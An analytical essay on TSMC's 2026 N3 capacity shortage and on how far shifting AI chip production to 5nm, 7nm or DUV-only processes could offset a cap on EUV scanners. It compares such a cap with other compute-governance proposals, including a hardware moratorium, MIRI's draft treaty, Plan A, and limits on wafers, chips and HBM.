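Nvidia moved its AI chips to N3 with Rubin, Google with TPU v7 and Amazon with Trainium3, all at about the same time. The node had mostly served phones and PCs. In March, Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They expected TSMC to run N3 above 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) puts N3 utilisation at around 70% in early 2025 and near or above 100% since late that year, partly because TSMC delayed maintenance.

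Chiam and colleagues blame a shortage of cleanroom space, the dust-free factory space that chipmaking tools need. TSMC cannot install more tools until it builds more cleanroom space. According to CNAS, TSMC invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, so the shortage stems from decisions it made while still unsure about AI demand.

TSMC added N3 capacity, but demand grew too. Jung (정, 2026), in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*, puts capacity at 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, with 180,000 expected by the end of 2026 and 210,000 by mid-2027. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) reported in June that 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month were not enough to meet demand. In September, Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight as AWS, MediaTek, TPU shift*, reported that N3, N2 and advanced packaging were all still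 in short supply.

AI customers kept moving to newer nodes through the year. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) described them in August as increasingly shifting to 3nm and 2nm. In April, in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said the company was converting 5nm tools to support N3 and sharing capacity flexibly among N7, N5 and N3. The conversion was still going on in October.

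TSMC's sales by node show no shift back to older nodes either. The first five columns below come from that call, from TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and from Zhang's (张) Chinese transcript of the October call, in *台积电法说会*. The last two columns are total revenue multiplied by each node's share. They are slightly too high because the shares apply only to wafer revenue, but the trend should be right.

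| 2026 | Total revenue | N3 share | N5 share | N7 share | Implied N3 revenue | Implied N5 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $35.9 billion | 25% | 36% | 13% | $9.0 billion | $12.9 billion |
| Second quarter | $40.2 billion | 30% | 33% | 11% | $12.1 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Third quarter | $46.7 billion | 33% | 28% | 10% | $15.4 billion | $13.1 billion |

N5's share of revenue fell by eight percentage points in two quarters because revenue from N3 and N2 grew, not because customers were abandoning N5. N5's revenue in dollars hardly changed.

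### Why the shortage says little about EUV

Nvidia, Google and Amazon must have chosen N3 well before the shortage, because TSMC works with customers at least two to three years in advance, according to a forum copy of an earlier TSMC statement on SemiWiki. Their move to N3 therefore doesn't prove that newer nodes make better use of EUV exposures.

Cleanroom space, rather than EUV exposures, limited production in 2026. A chipmaker short of cleanroom space wants the most compute from each wafer, and estimates put N3's compute per wafer at 1.12 to 1.9 times that of the 5nm class. The two nodes provide roughly equal compute per EUV exposure. TSMC would therefore have preferred N3 even if N3 provided somewhat less compute per exposure.

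TSMC seems to have found enough scanners for the expansion. An extra 50,000 to 60,000 N3 wafers a month, at 19 exposures each, require 11 to 14 million exposures a year. That takes 9 to 11 scanners at ASML's rated speed, or 19 to 23 at the speed Dylan Patel assumes. ASML shipped 48 in 2025, and the converted N5 lines already had some. In July of that year, TSMC's chief financial officer said he foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans. But by October he was describing equipment supply as tight, according to Zhang, though he did not single out EUV.

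The conversion of N5 tools is slightly better evidence, because it trades wafers on one node for wafers on another. Giving up 100 N5 wafers frees 1,400 EUV exposures, enough for about 70 N3 wafers. By TSMC's density and speed figures, those 70 wafers provide 7% to 32% more compute than the 100 they replace. For workloads that spend much of their time waiting for memory, they could provide about a fifth less. The trade therefore sacrifices little compute even if scanners are scarce, and TSMC had customers waiting with finished N3 designs. I would expect a company to make the same decision even if it had never counted its exposures.

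### How much capacity the older nodes have

TSMC does not publish its N5 or N7 capacity, and Dwarkesh Patel's figure of 150,000 7nm wafers a month was a guess. Revenue allows a rough estimate. N5 revenue was 1.1 times N3 revenue in the second quarter, and a 5nm wafer costs about 80% as much as a 3nm wafer in the price list used by *Defying Moore*. So TSMC must have sold nearly 1.4 times as many N5 wafers as N3 wafers. If it sold 130,000 to 175,000 N3 wafers a month, it sold 180,000 to 240,000 N5 wafers a month. The same method gives 75,000 to 100,000 for N7.

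The older-node wafers now being made already have buyers. N7 lines may also have idle capacity, though TSMC has probably used some of it by sharing work among nodes. AI companies would mostly have to outbid other customers, as they have on N3. CNAS warns that long-term contracts can make capacity unavailable at any price, which would slow the move to older nodes.

Using 50,000 5nm-class wafers a month, about a quarter of the total, for AI processors as well designed as Rubin would add the equivalent of 6 to 7 gigawatts of Rubin compute a year. Using every N7 wafer would add about 4 to 8 gigawatts. Either would be a useful addition to the 25 gigawatts that Enverus forecasts for 2030, though those wafers would no longer supply chips for phones, cars and network equipment.

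The 5nm reserve is also shrinking because TSMC is converting N5 tools to N3. TSMC could presumably convert them back, since the two nodes evidently share much of their equipment, but it has not said how long conversion takes.

### What runs short when an N3 line switches to N5

An N3 line that makes 10,000 wafers a month with 20 EUV exposures each uses 200,000 exposures a month, enough for about 14,300 N5 wafers at 14 exposures each. If the line switched to N5, the scanners would stay in place and do the same amount of work, but everything else in the factory would have to handle 43% more wafers.

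No published source gives the number of etching and deposition tools for each node, so the table uses mask counts as a stand-in. Patel counts about 70 masks for 3nm, 50 of them for DUV. The calculation assumes that N5 also uses 50 DUV masks and that each mask requires one round of coating, etching, deposition and cleaning.

| Per month | N3 line | Same scanners on N5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 10,000 | 14,300 | +43% |
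| EUV exposures | 200,000 | 200,000 | None |
| DUV exposures | 500,000 | 714,000 | +43% |
| Rounds of other processing | 700,000 | 914,000 | +31% |
| Compute, on TSMC's figures (N3 = 1) | 1 | 0.76–0.93 | −7% to −24% |

A little more than one additional immersion scanner, running at its rated speed, could make the extra DUV exposures. The other processing is harder to add, because it needs nearly a third more of many kinds of tools and the cleanroom space to house them.

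Without them, a line in a full factory could make only about 10,900 N5 wafers a month and would leave 23% of its EUV exposures unused. Its compute output would be 0.58 to 0.71 times the N3 line's. Even with the speedups published in *Defying Moore*, the case most favourable to N5, it would roughly match the N3 line's output instead of exceeding it by 28%.

TSMC could partly remedy this by sending some N5 layers to its N7 factories, which have plenty of DUV scanners and etchers. Chiam and colleagues say that it already sends some N3 layers to other factories to free capacity. Sending layers out would be faster than moving EUV scanners between sites. Patel says that ASML takes each new scanner apart, flies it to the customer, and rebuilds and tests it there, which takes many months. Moving a used one would probably not be much quicker.

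More wafers also mean more dies to package. Chiam and colleagues thought in March that packaging was becoming less of a constraint, but noted that TSMC had planned it around the expected supply of N3 wafers. A sudden rise in the number of large dies would upset that plan.

The factory problem is several times larger for 7nm. Matching 10,000 N3 wafers takes roughly 27,000 to 40,000 N7 wafers. If each N7 wafer goes through at least 80 rounds of lithography, as Fedasiuk and Torres say of 7nm chips, the factory has to do three to four and a half times as much processing as it would for the N3 wafers. N7, the DUV-only process, looks best when only EUV exposures are counted, but it needs by far the most cleanroom space.

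### Continuing Blackwell or designing a new chip

Making an existing chip designed for an older node is by far the fastest way to use that node. Blackwell already has masks, working software and customers, and Chiam and colleagues expected it to ship in larger volumes than Rubin in 2026. Production takes about three months, so extra wafers started today would become usable chips by the spring.

Blackwell's drawback is that a more modern design on the same process might get about twice as much 4-bit compute from each wafer. A modern design would also need less memory for the same compute. Rubin has 50% more HBM than the original Blackwell but 3.5 times the 4-bit throughput, so Blackwell uses about 2.3 times as much HBM for the same 4-bit compute. Most HBM also needs EUV exposures of its own.

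A new design takes time, however. The 18-month timeline in *Defying Moore* ends with tests of the first working chips. Volume production adds at least another three months, and a serious fault in the first chips would mean changing some masks and waiting for new wafers. The timeline also excludes the time spent deciding what to build. Nvidia could shorten that step by adapting Rubin, but it would have to redo the circuits for the older process.

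Suppose one line starts Blackwell wafers now and delivers them from month 3. A second line stays idle until month 21, when it begins delivering wafers of a new design that provide twice as much compute each. The second line does not catch up in total compute until month 39. Rather than leave a line idle, a chipmaker would make Blackwell first and switch when the new chip was ready, as long as it could spare the engineers to design a processor for a node that its customers were otherwise leaving.

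CNAS reports that in March 2026 Nvidia redirected TSMC capacity from the H200, an older 5nm-class chip, to the newer Vera Rubin. The two chips use different nodes, so the capacity that moved must have been either packaging or wafer capacity that TSMC could convert. Uncertainty over export rules had stalled H200 sales to China, while Rubin had confirmed orders. A company short of EUV exposures, with willing buyers for the older chip, might well choose differently.

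Cleanroom space should soon become less scarce. Wei says a new factory needs one or two years after construction to reach full output, but several N3 factories are already well under way. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) lists openings in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and in Tainan again and Kumamoto, Japan, in 2028. If those dates hold and EUV scanners become the tightest constraint in 2028 or 2029, as Patel expects, TSMC will have more room for older-node wafers around the time it has a reason to make them. In that case, a company that decided in 2026 to design a new chip for those wafers would have it ready just in time.

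## What node choice does to a limit on EUV tools

Using older nodes would loosen a severe limit on EUV scanners much more than a mild one. Under a freeze on new scanners, chipmakers could recover one or two months of growth in AI compute this way. Under a cut that left enough exposures for only a few gigawatts of AI data centres a year, they could recover five to ten months. Most detailed plans for slowing AI would instead limit chips or how companies use them, and node choice hardly affects such limits.

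### What the proposals would limit

The proposal closest to a tool cap is *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026), by the technology executive Itay Knaan Harpaz. It would halt the production and sale of new AI accelerators for data-centre training clusters. Governments would enforce the halt through export controls on EUV equipment and agreements with chip factories. Knaan Harpaz argues that ideas spread freely and data centres are easy to hide, but a leading chip factory costs over $20 billion and depends on scanners from a single company.

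That last point does not hold for a 7nm factory that uses only DUV. This would not matter if every factory agreed to stop making AI accelerators. But if only the export controls worked, factories could keep using the EUV scanners they already have, and could make 7nm accelerators with DUV alone. Knaan Harpaz lists several ways the moratorium might fail, including better algorithms and existing stocks of chips, but DUV is not among them.

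Most other calls to restrict ASML's exports concern only China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends stronger controls on US and allied chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead in AI. A ban on exports to every country would instead freeze the number of scanners in nearly all the world's leading factories. The scanners already there would keep working as long as ASML serviced them.

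The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that mainly limits chips and their use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be housed in a declared, monitored facility. Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would apply mainly to countries outside the agreement.

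MIRI's notes on the treaty's chip-production article, on the website If Anyone Builds It, suggest monitoring HBM production, logic factories, packaging, and key inputs such as EUV scanners. Members could normally expect approval to buy AI chips from one another, but not chipmaking equipment. This is because chips last only a few years, while a country that built a supply chain and then left the treaty could keep making them for much longer. If monitoring proved impossible, the fallback would be a ban on making new AI chips.

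Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would also control chips. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* has superintelligence otherwise arriving in 2030 in its scenario. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, explains the hardware rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that both could audit. Factories and buyers would have to register and accept inspections, according to Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, also in Astral Codex Ten. None of the rules he lists limits scanners, and the plan expects compute production to grow in the 2030s.

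*How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project's set of proposals for the United States alone, begins with a temporary pause on improving the most capable models. One way to enforce the pause would be to make companies use their compute to run models instead of training them.

MIRI's treaty and Plan A would both cover AI chips made at 7nm. Node choice would therefore not change how much compute the rules allow, though it would change how many factories inspectors have to visit. Node choice matters far more under a rule that limits only scanners or exposures, which the following calculations assume.

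### How much time chipmakers could win back

To turn a gain in output into time, one can compare it with the growth of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the world's 8-bit AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. If growth continued at that rate without a limit, an M-fold increase in compute would be worth

months = 12 × ln M ÷ ln 2.6

A doubling is therefore worth about nine months. The table applies this formula to the earlier estimates of compute per EUV exposure, including the exposures for memory. It assumes that factories have room for any number of wafers and an N7+ wafer carries as much compute as an N7 wafer.

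| Change from N3 logic | Compute per exposure (N3 = 1) | Months won back |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the 5nm class | 0.85–1.1 | 1 at most |
| Forward to N2 | 1.1–1.2 | 1–2 |
| N6 or N7+, with four or five EUV exposures | 1.0–1.35 | 0–4 |
| All logic on DUV | 1.7–2.5 | 7–12 |

If EUV tools are limited, shifting production among the nodes that use a lot of EUV barely increases AI compute, and shifting it to N6 or N7+ helps only a little. A large gain requires logic made without any EUV, and communication between chips would reduce that gain for services that need fast answers.

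The conversion to months depends on the growth rate. Epoch AI's figure for growth in the capacity to run AI agents is 4.6 times a year. At that rate, a doubling is worth only five and a half months of growth, and all-DUV logic is worth four to seven months.

Under a long-lasting limit, hardware would no longer grow at either rate, and better software would account for more of the progress. The paper on MIRI's draft treaty cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued while chip output stayed flat, developers with 2.2 times as much compute could reach a given ability about nine months earlier.

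MIRI's treaty would restrict software research too. If software stopped improving and chip output stayed constant, 2.2 times the output would shorten the whole wait for a given amount of new compute, for example from five years to 27 months. Node choice could therefore matter most under the strictest regime, if that regime limited scanners but not chips.

### A freeze, a cap and a deep cut

If ASML meets its plans for 2026, factories will have roughly 320 to 370 EUV scanners by the end of that year. At Patel's figure of 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, those scanners could support 90 to 105 gigawatts of new AI data centres a year if they were used only for AI. With a quarter of the exposures going to AI, they could support 23 to 26 gigawatts. That is about what Enverus expects AI to reach in 2030, so on its forecast a freeze on new scanners would hardly slow AI before then.

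On Patel's forecast, a freeze would have a larger effect. It would leave the industry with about half of the 700 scanners that he expects by 2030, a loss worth about nine months of growth. But chipmakers have two easier ways to respond than changing nodes:

- They could give AI more of the exposures. Raising its share from a quarter to a half would win back all nine months, at the expense of phones and computers.
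- They could speed up their scanners. Going from 160 to 220 wafers an hour would be worth about four months.

A cap on exposures would remove the benefit of faster scanners, since each pass would count regardless of the scanner's speed. Regulators would also have to decide how to count high-NA exposures and whether to cap all exposures or only those for AI. If the cap covered all exposures, AI companies could still outbid phone makers for them. If it covered only AI, inspectors would have to trace where each wafer of DRAM ended up, because the same factories make memory for phones and servers.

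If chipmakers used up these options, they could turn to DUV-only logic. TSMC's existing N7 lines could make enough chips for 4 to 8 gigawatts a year if they made nothing else. Each gigawatt moved from N3 to N7 saves 1.1 million EUV exposures, enough for another 0.55 gigawatts of N3 systems, including their memory. The next table shows how much this adds under looser and tighter limits.

| Gigawatts a year that AI's exposures support on N3 | Gigawatts a year with all N7 lines added | Increase | Months won back |
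|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 27–29 | 1.1–1.2× | 1–2 |
| 10 | 12–14 | 1.2–1.4× | 2–5 |
| 5 | 7–9 | 1.4–1.9× | 5–8 |
| 2.5 | 4.7–5.6 | 1.9–2.2× | 8–10 |

The same N7 lines matter more as the limit tightens, because they add a roughly fixed amount to a shrinking total. In the last row, the gain stops at 2.2 times because memory and the remaining 5nm logic would use every available exposure. To increase the gain further, chipmakers would also have to make memory without EUV, as Micron did with its 1β process. If they made all memory and logic without EUV, even a complete ban on it would not stop production.

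At the mild end of the table, the obstacle is factory space. Making 25 gigawatts of logic a year on N7 would take about 300,000 to 460,000 wafers a month, three to six times TSMC's present N7 output. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major factory upgrade takes about two years, and a modern 7nm design would take about as long. The effect of a sudden deep cut would therefore be full at first and weaken later. If governments announced the cut two years ahead, chipmakers could have the design and the lines ready when it began.

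The financial incentive to switch from N3 to N7 also grows as EUV exposures become scarcer. *Defying Moore* uses a price list in which an N7 wafer costs about 65% as much as an N3 wafer. It takes 2.6 to 4 N7 wafers to match the compute of one N3 wafer, so the same compute costs 1.7 to 2.6 times as much on N7. Switching saves 20 exposures per N3 wafer replaced, so it pays off once an exposure is worth 4% to 8% of the price of an N3 wafer. No one would pay that while exposures are plentiful, but under a binding limit the price of AI processors would easily justify it.

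### Covering DUV scanners too

The obvious way to close the gap is to limit DUV immersion scanners as well. A gigawatt of 7nm compute takes 146,000 to 220,000 wafers. If each wafer needs 92 to 116 passes and a scanner makes 2.4 million passes a year, each gigawatt a year requires six to eleven immersion scanners. ASML's 2026 capacity is about 130 of these scanners, which could print the logic for 12 to 23 gigawatts a year, as much as a freeze on EUV might leave for AI.

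A rule for both kinds of scanner could follow the export controls that Fedasiuk and Torres propose in their report for AEI. Current US controls depend partly on which process a buyer says it will use a machine for, but SMIC has tested a scanner designed for 28nm chips on 7nm production. Fedasiuk and Torres would have regulators judge each machine's capability by measurable properties such as its wavelength, aperture, alignment accuracy and use of immersion. Any machine above the thresholds would need a licence, whatever its label. The rule would later extend to vital components, so that a buyer could not import a scanner in pieces. It would also cover servicing.

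For a worldwide cap, the same test would decide which scanners to count. A high-end immersion scanner would count because it can make 7nm chips by multipatterning, even if its owner currently uses it for something simpler. Regulators would need to revisit the thresholds as chipmakers found new ways to upgrade old machines. The US government had to do something similar in December 2024, when it restricted software that could convert DUV scanners for advanced multipatterning. But Fedasiuk and Torres say Chinese engineers have reportedly continued to develop their own tools.

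The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed in January 2023 to restrict some lithography machines. The Dutch did not extend their controls to more of the advanced DUV equipment until September 2024, and Chinese chipmakers stockpiled in the meantime. A cap on EUV tools that took years to negotiate would likewise give every chipmaker time to stockpile.

The main objection to restricting DUV immersion scanners is that it would harm other chip production, since they make many ordinary chips and print most of the layers on advanced ones. There is also no obvious threshold, because SemiAnalysis calculates that even a dry DUV scanner could print N7's tightest lines. A threshold strict enough to block 7nm production would therefore cover a large part of the chip industry.

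ASML and the Dutch government would resist too. China bought nearly $12 billion of ASML's equipment in 2024, over a third of the company's revenue. The United States could try to compel them, since ASML's light sources come from a California company, Cymer, and American rules can apply to foreign products made with American technology. Fedasiuk and Torres treat that as a last resort. Under a global cap, compulsion would also turn an agreement that depends on cooperation into one imposed by a single country.

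### Weighting exposures by node

Regulators could keep the limit on EUV but count exposures more heavily when they produce more compute. If each exposure's weight were proportional to the compute it adds, chipmakers could not get more compute under the limit by switching between EUV nodes.

This would require agreement on figures that are now very uncertain. Estimates of N6's compute per exposure, before counting memory, range from 0.85 to 2.8 times N3's. If regulators set N6's weight too low, they would encourage companies to use N6, and if they set it too high, they would push companies towards N3. Chipmakers would have to disclose exposure counts that they now keep secret, and could argue over whether a variant such as N3E is a new node. A phone chip and an AI processor made on the same process would also carry the same weight, although the phone chip adds little AI compute.

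A more basic flaw is that weighting EUV exposures can't cover DUV-only logic, the route with the largest gain, because it uses none. A regulator that tried to fix this by counting the compute itself against the limit would in effect be limiting AI chips.

### Limiting wafers, chips or memory

A limit on advanced wafers would reverse the incentive, because a chipmaker with a fixed number of wafers would choose N2 or N3. If the limit covered 7nm wafers too, it would make DUV production at 7nm much less attractive. The limit would also restrict phone and computer chips unless inspectors distinguished them from AI chips.

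Limits on factories also need to define carefully what counts as one factory. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC factories joined by a bridge that carries wafers automatically between them. They work as one factory, but the US government had put only one of them on its trade blacklist. A company could exploit a wafer limit in the same way, by starting a wafer in one building and finishing it in another.

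A limit on finished AI chips avoids the node problem, which is a good reason for MIRI to count in H100s. According to MIRI's notes, inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large amount of HBM and their matrix-multiplication circuits. But the count depends on which numerical precision the rule uses. Rubin is worth about four H100s at 16 bits, but nearly nine at 8 bits, so an unmonitored cluster limited to 16 H100s could hold four Rubins by the 16-bit measure but only one by the 8-bit measure. Designers could also weaken whichever property the rule used, much as Nvidia cut Rubin's 8-bit integer performance.

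Ordinary processors could also become a substitute. According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. No one could assemble that many in secret today. If production of consumer hardware were on course to double from its current level, Plan A suggests limiting it through tradable permits or redesigning the chips so that they could not train AI.

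HBM may be the best single component to limit. Three companies make most of it, phones do not use it, and AI processors on every node need it. While an EUV limit might favour older designs, an HBM limit would give chipmakers a reason to move to newer ones, because Blackwell needs about 2.3 times as much HBM as the newer Rubin for the same 4-bit compute.

Ordinary DRAM is too slow to replace HBM for generating text. Training and reading long prompts depend less on memory bandwidth, so designers could use less HBM for those tasks and accept some loss of speed. An HBM limit would therefore restrict serving models more than training them, which is the opposite of what is needed if the aim is to stop developers from training more capable ones. Stacking DRAM chips into HBM is also a separate step from making them, so inspectors would have to watch packaging plants as well as memory factories.

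### Whether a leaky cap is worth having

Defenders of a tool cap can reply that it does not have to prevent every workaround. Replacing N3 logic with DUV-only 7nm logic requires about 3 to 4.5 times as much factory processing, and the finished chips need 1.4 to 2.2 times as much power. A company might accept those requirements, but the larger factories and data centres would be harder to hide, which supports Knaan Harpaz's argument for concentrating on hardware.

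A cap on tools would also leave countries with fewer chips if an agreement failed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that a race to superintelligence after Plan A broke down would be much faster and more dangerous than one without the plan. Similarly, MIRI's paper says existing AI chips would let a country that left the treaty it proposes move quickly. If governments had dismantled the chip supply chain, rebuilding it might take a decade or more. A freeze on scanners would be a much smaller obstacle, but it would still limit the stock of chips. DUV lines built to get round the freeze would reduce this advantage, because they would remain after it ended.

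Critics reply that such a cap would push production to tools that governments watch less closely. ASML shipped 374 DUV scanners of all kinds in 2024, compared with 48 EUV scanners in 2025. China has several hundred DUV machines and is building its own. Plan A depends on knowing where new AI chips come from, which is fairly easy while a few factories make nearly all of them. A cap that made 7nm production profitable in more places would make them harder to trace.

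A limit on EUV tools would also affect chipmakers unevenly, restricting TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the Korean memory makers but not SMIC. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China gains when others slow down and China does not. It also argues that treating AI like a weapon that governments can count and cap is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on a whole industrial base. Node choice makes this objection more specific, because the same number of scanners can support very different amounts of compute depending on the node.

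China's advantage might not last, because China is also trying to make EUV scanners. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) relays a Reuters report that former ASML engineers had built a prototype there, partly from older ASML machines. A cap enforced through ASML's sales would not cover scanners from that programme, so China would have to accept inspections of its own toolmakers for the cap to include them.

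The critics are right about a cap on its own, especially a severe one, but their objection is weaker if the cap is combined with the chip monitoring that MIRI and Plan A propose. An inspector at a packaging plant can count the processors being joined to HBM whether they come from an EUV or a DUV line, and the larger number of older chips would make a diversion easier to notice.
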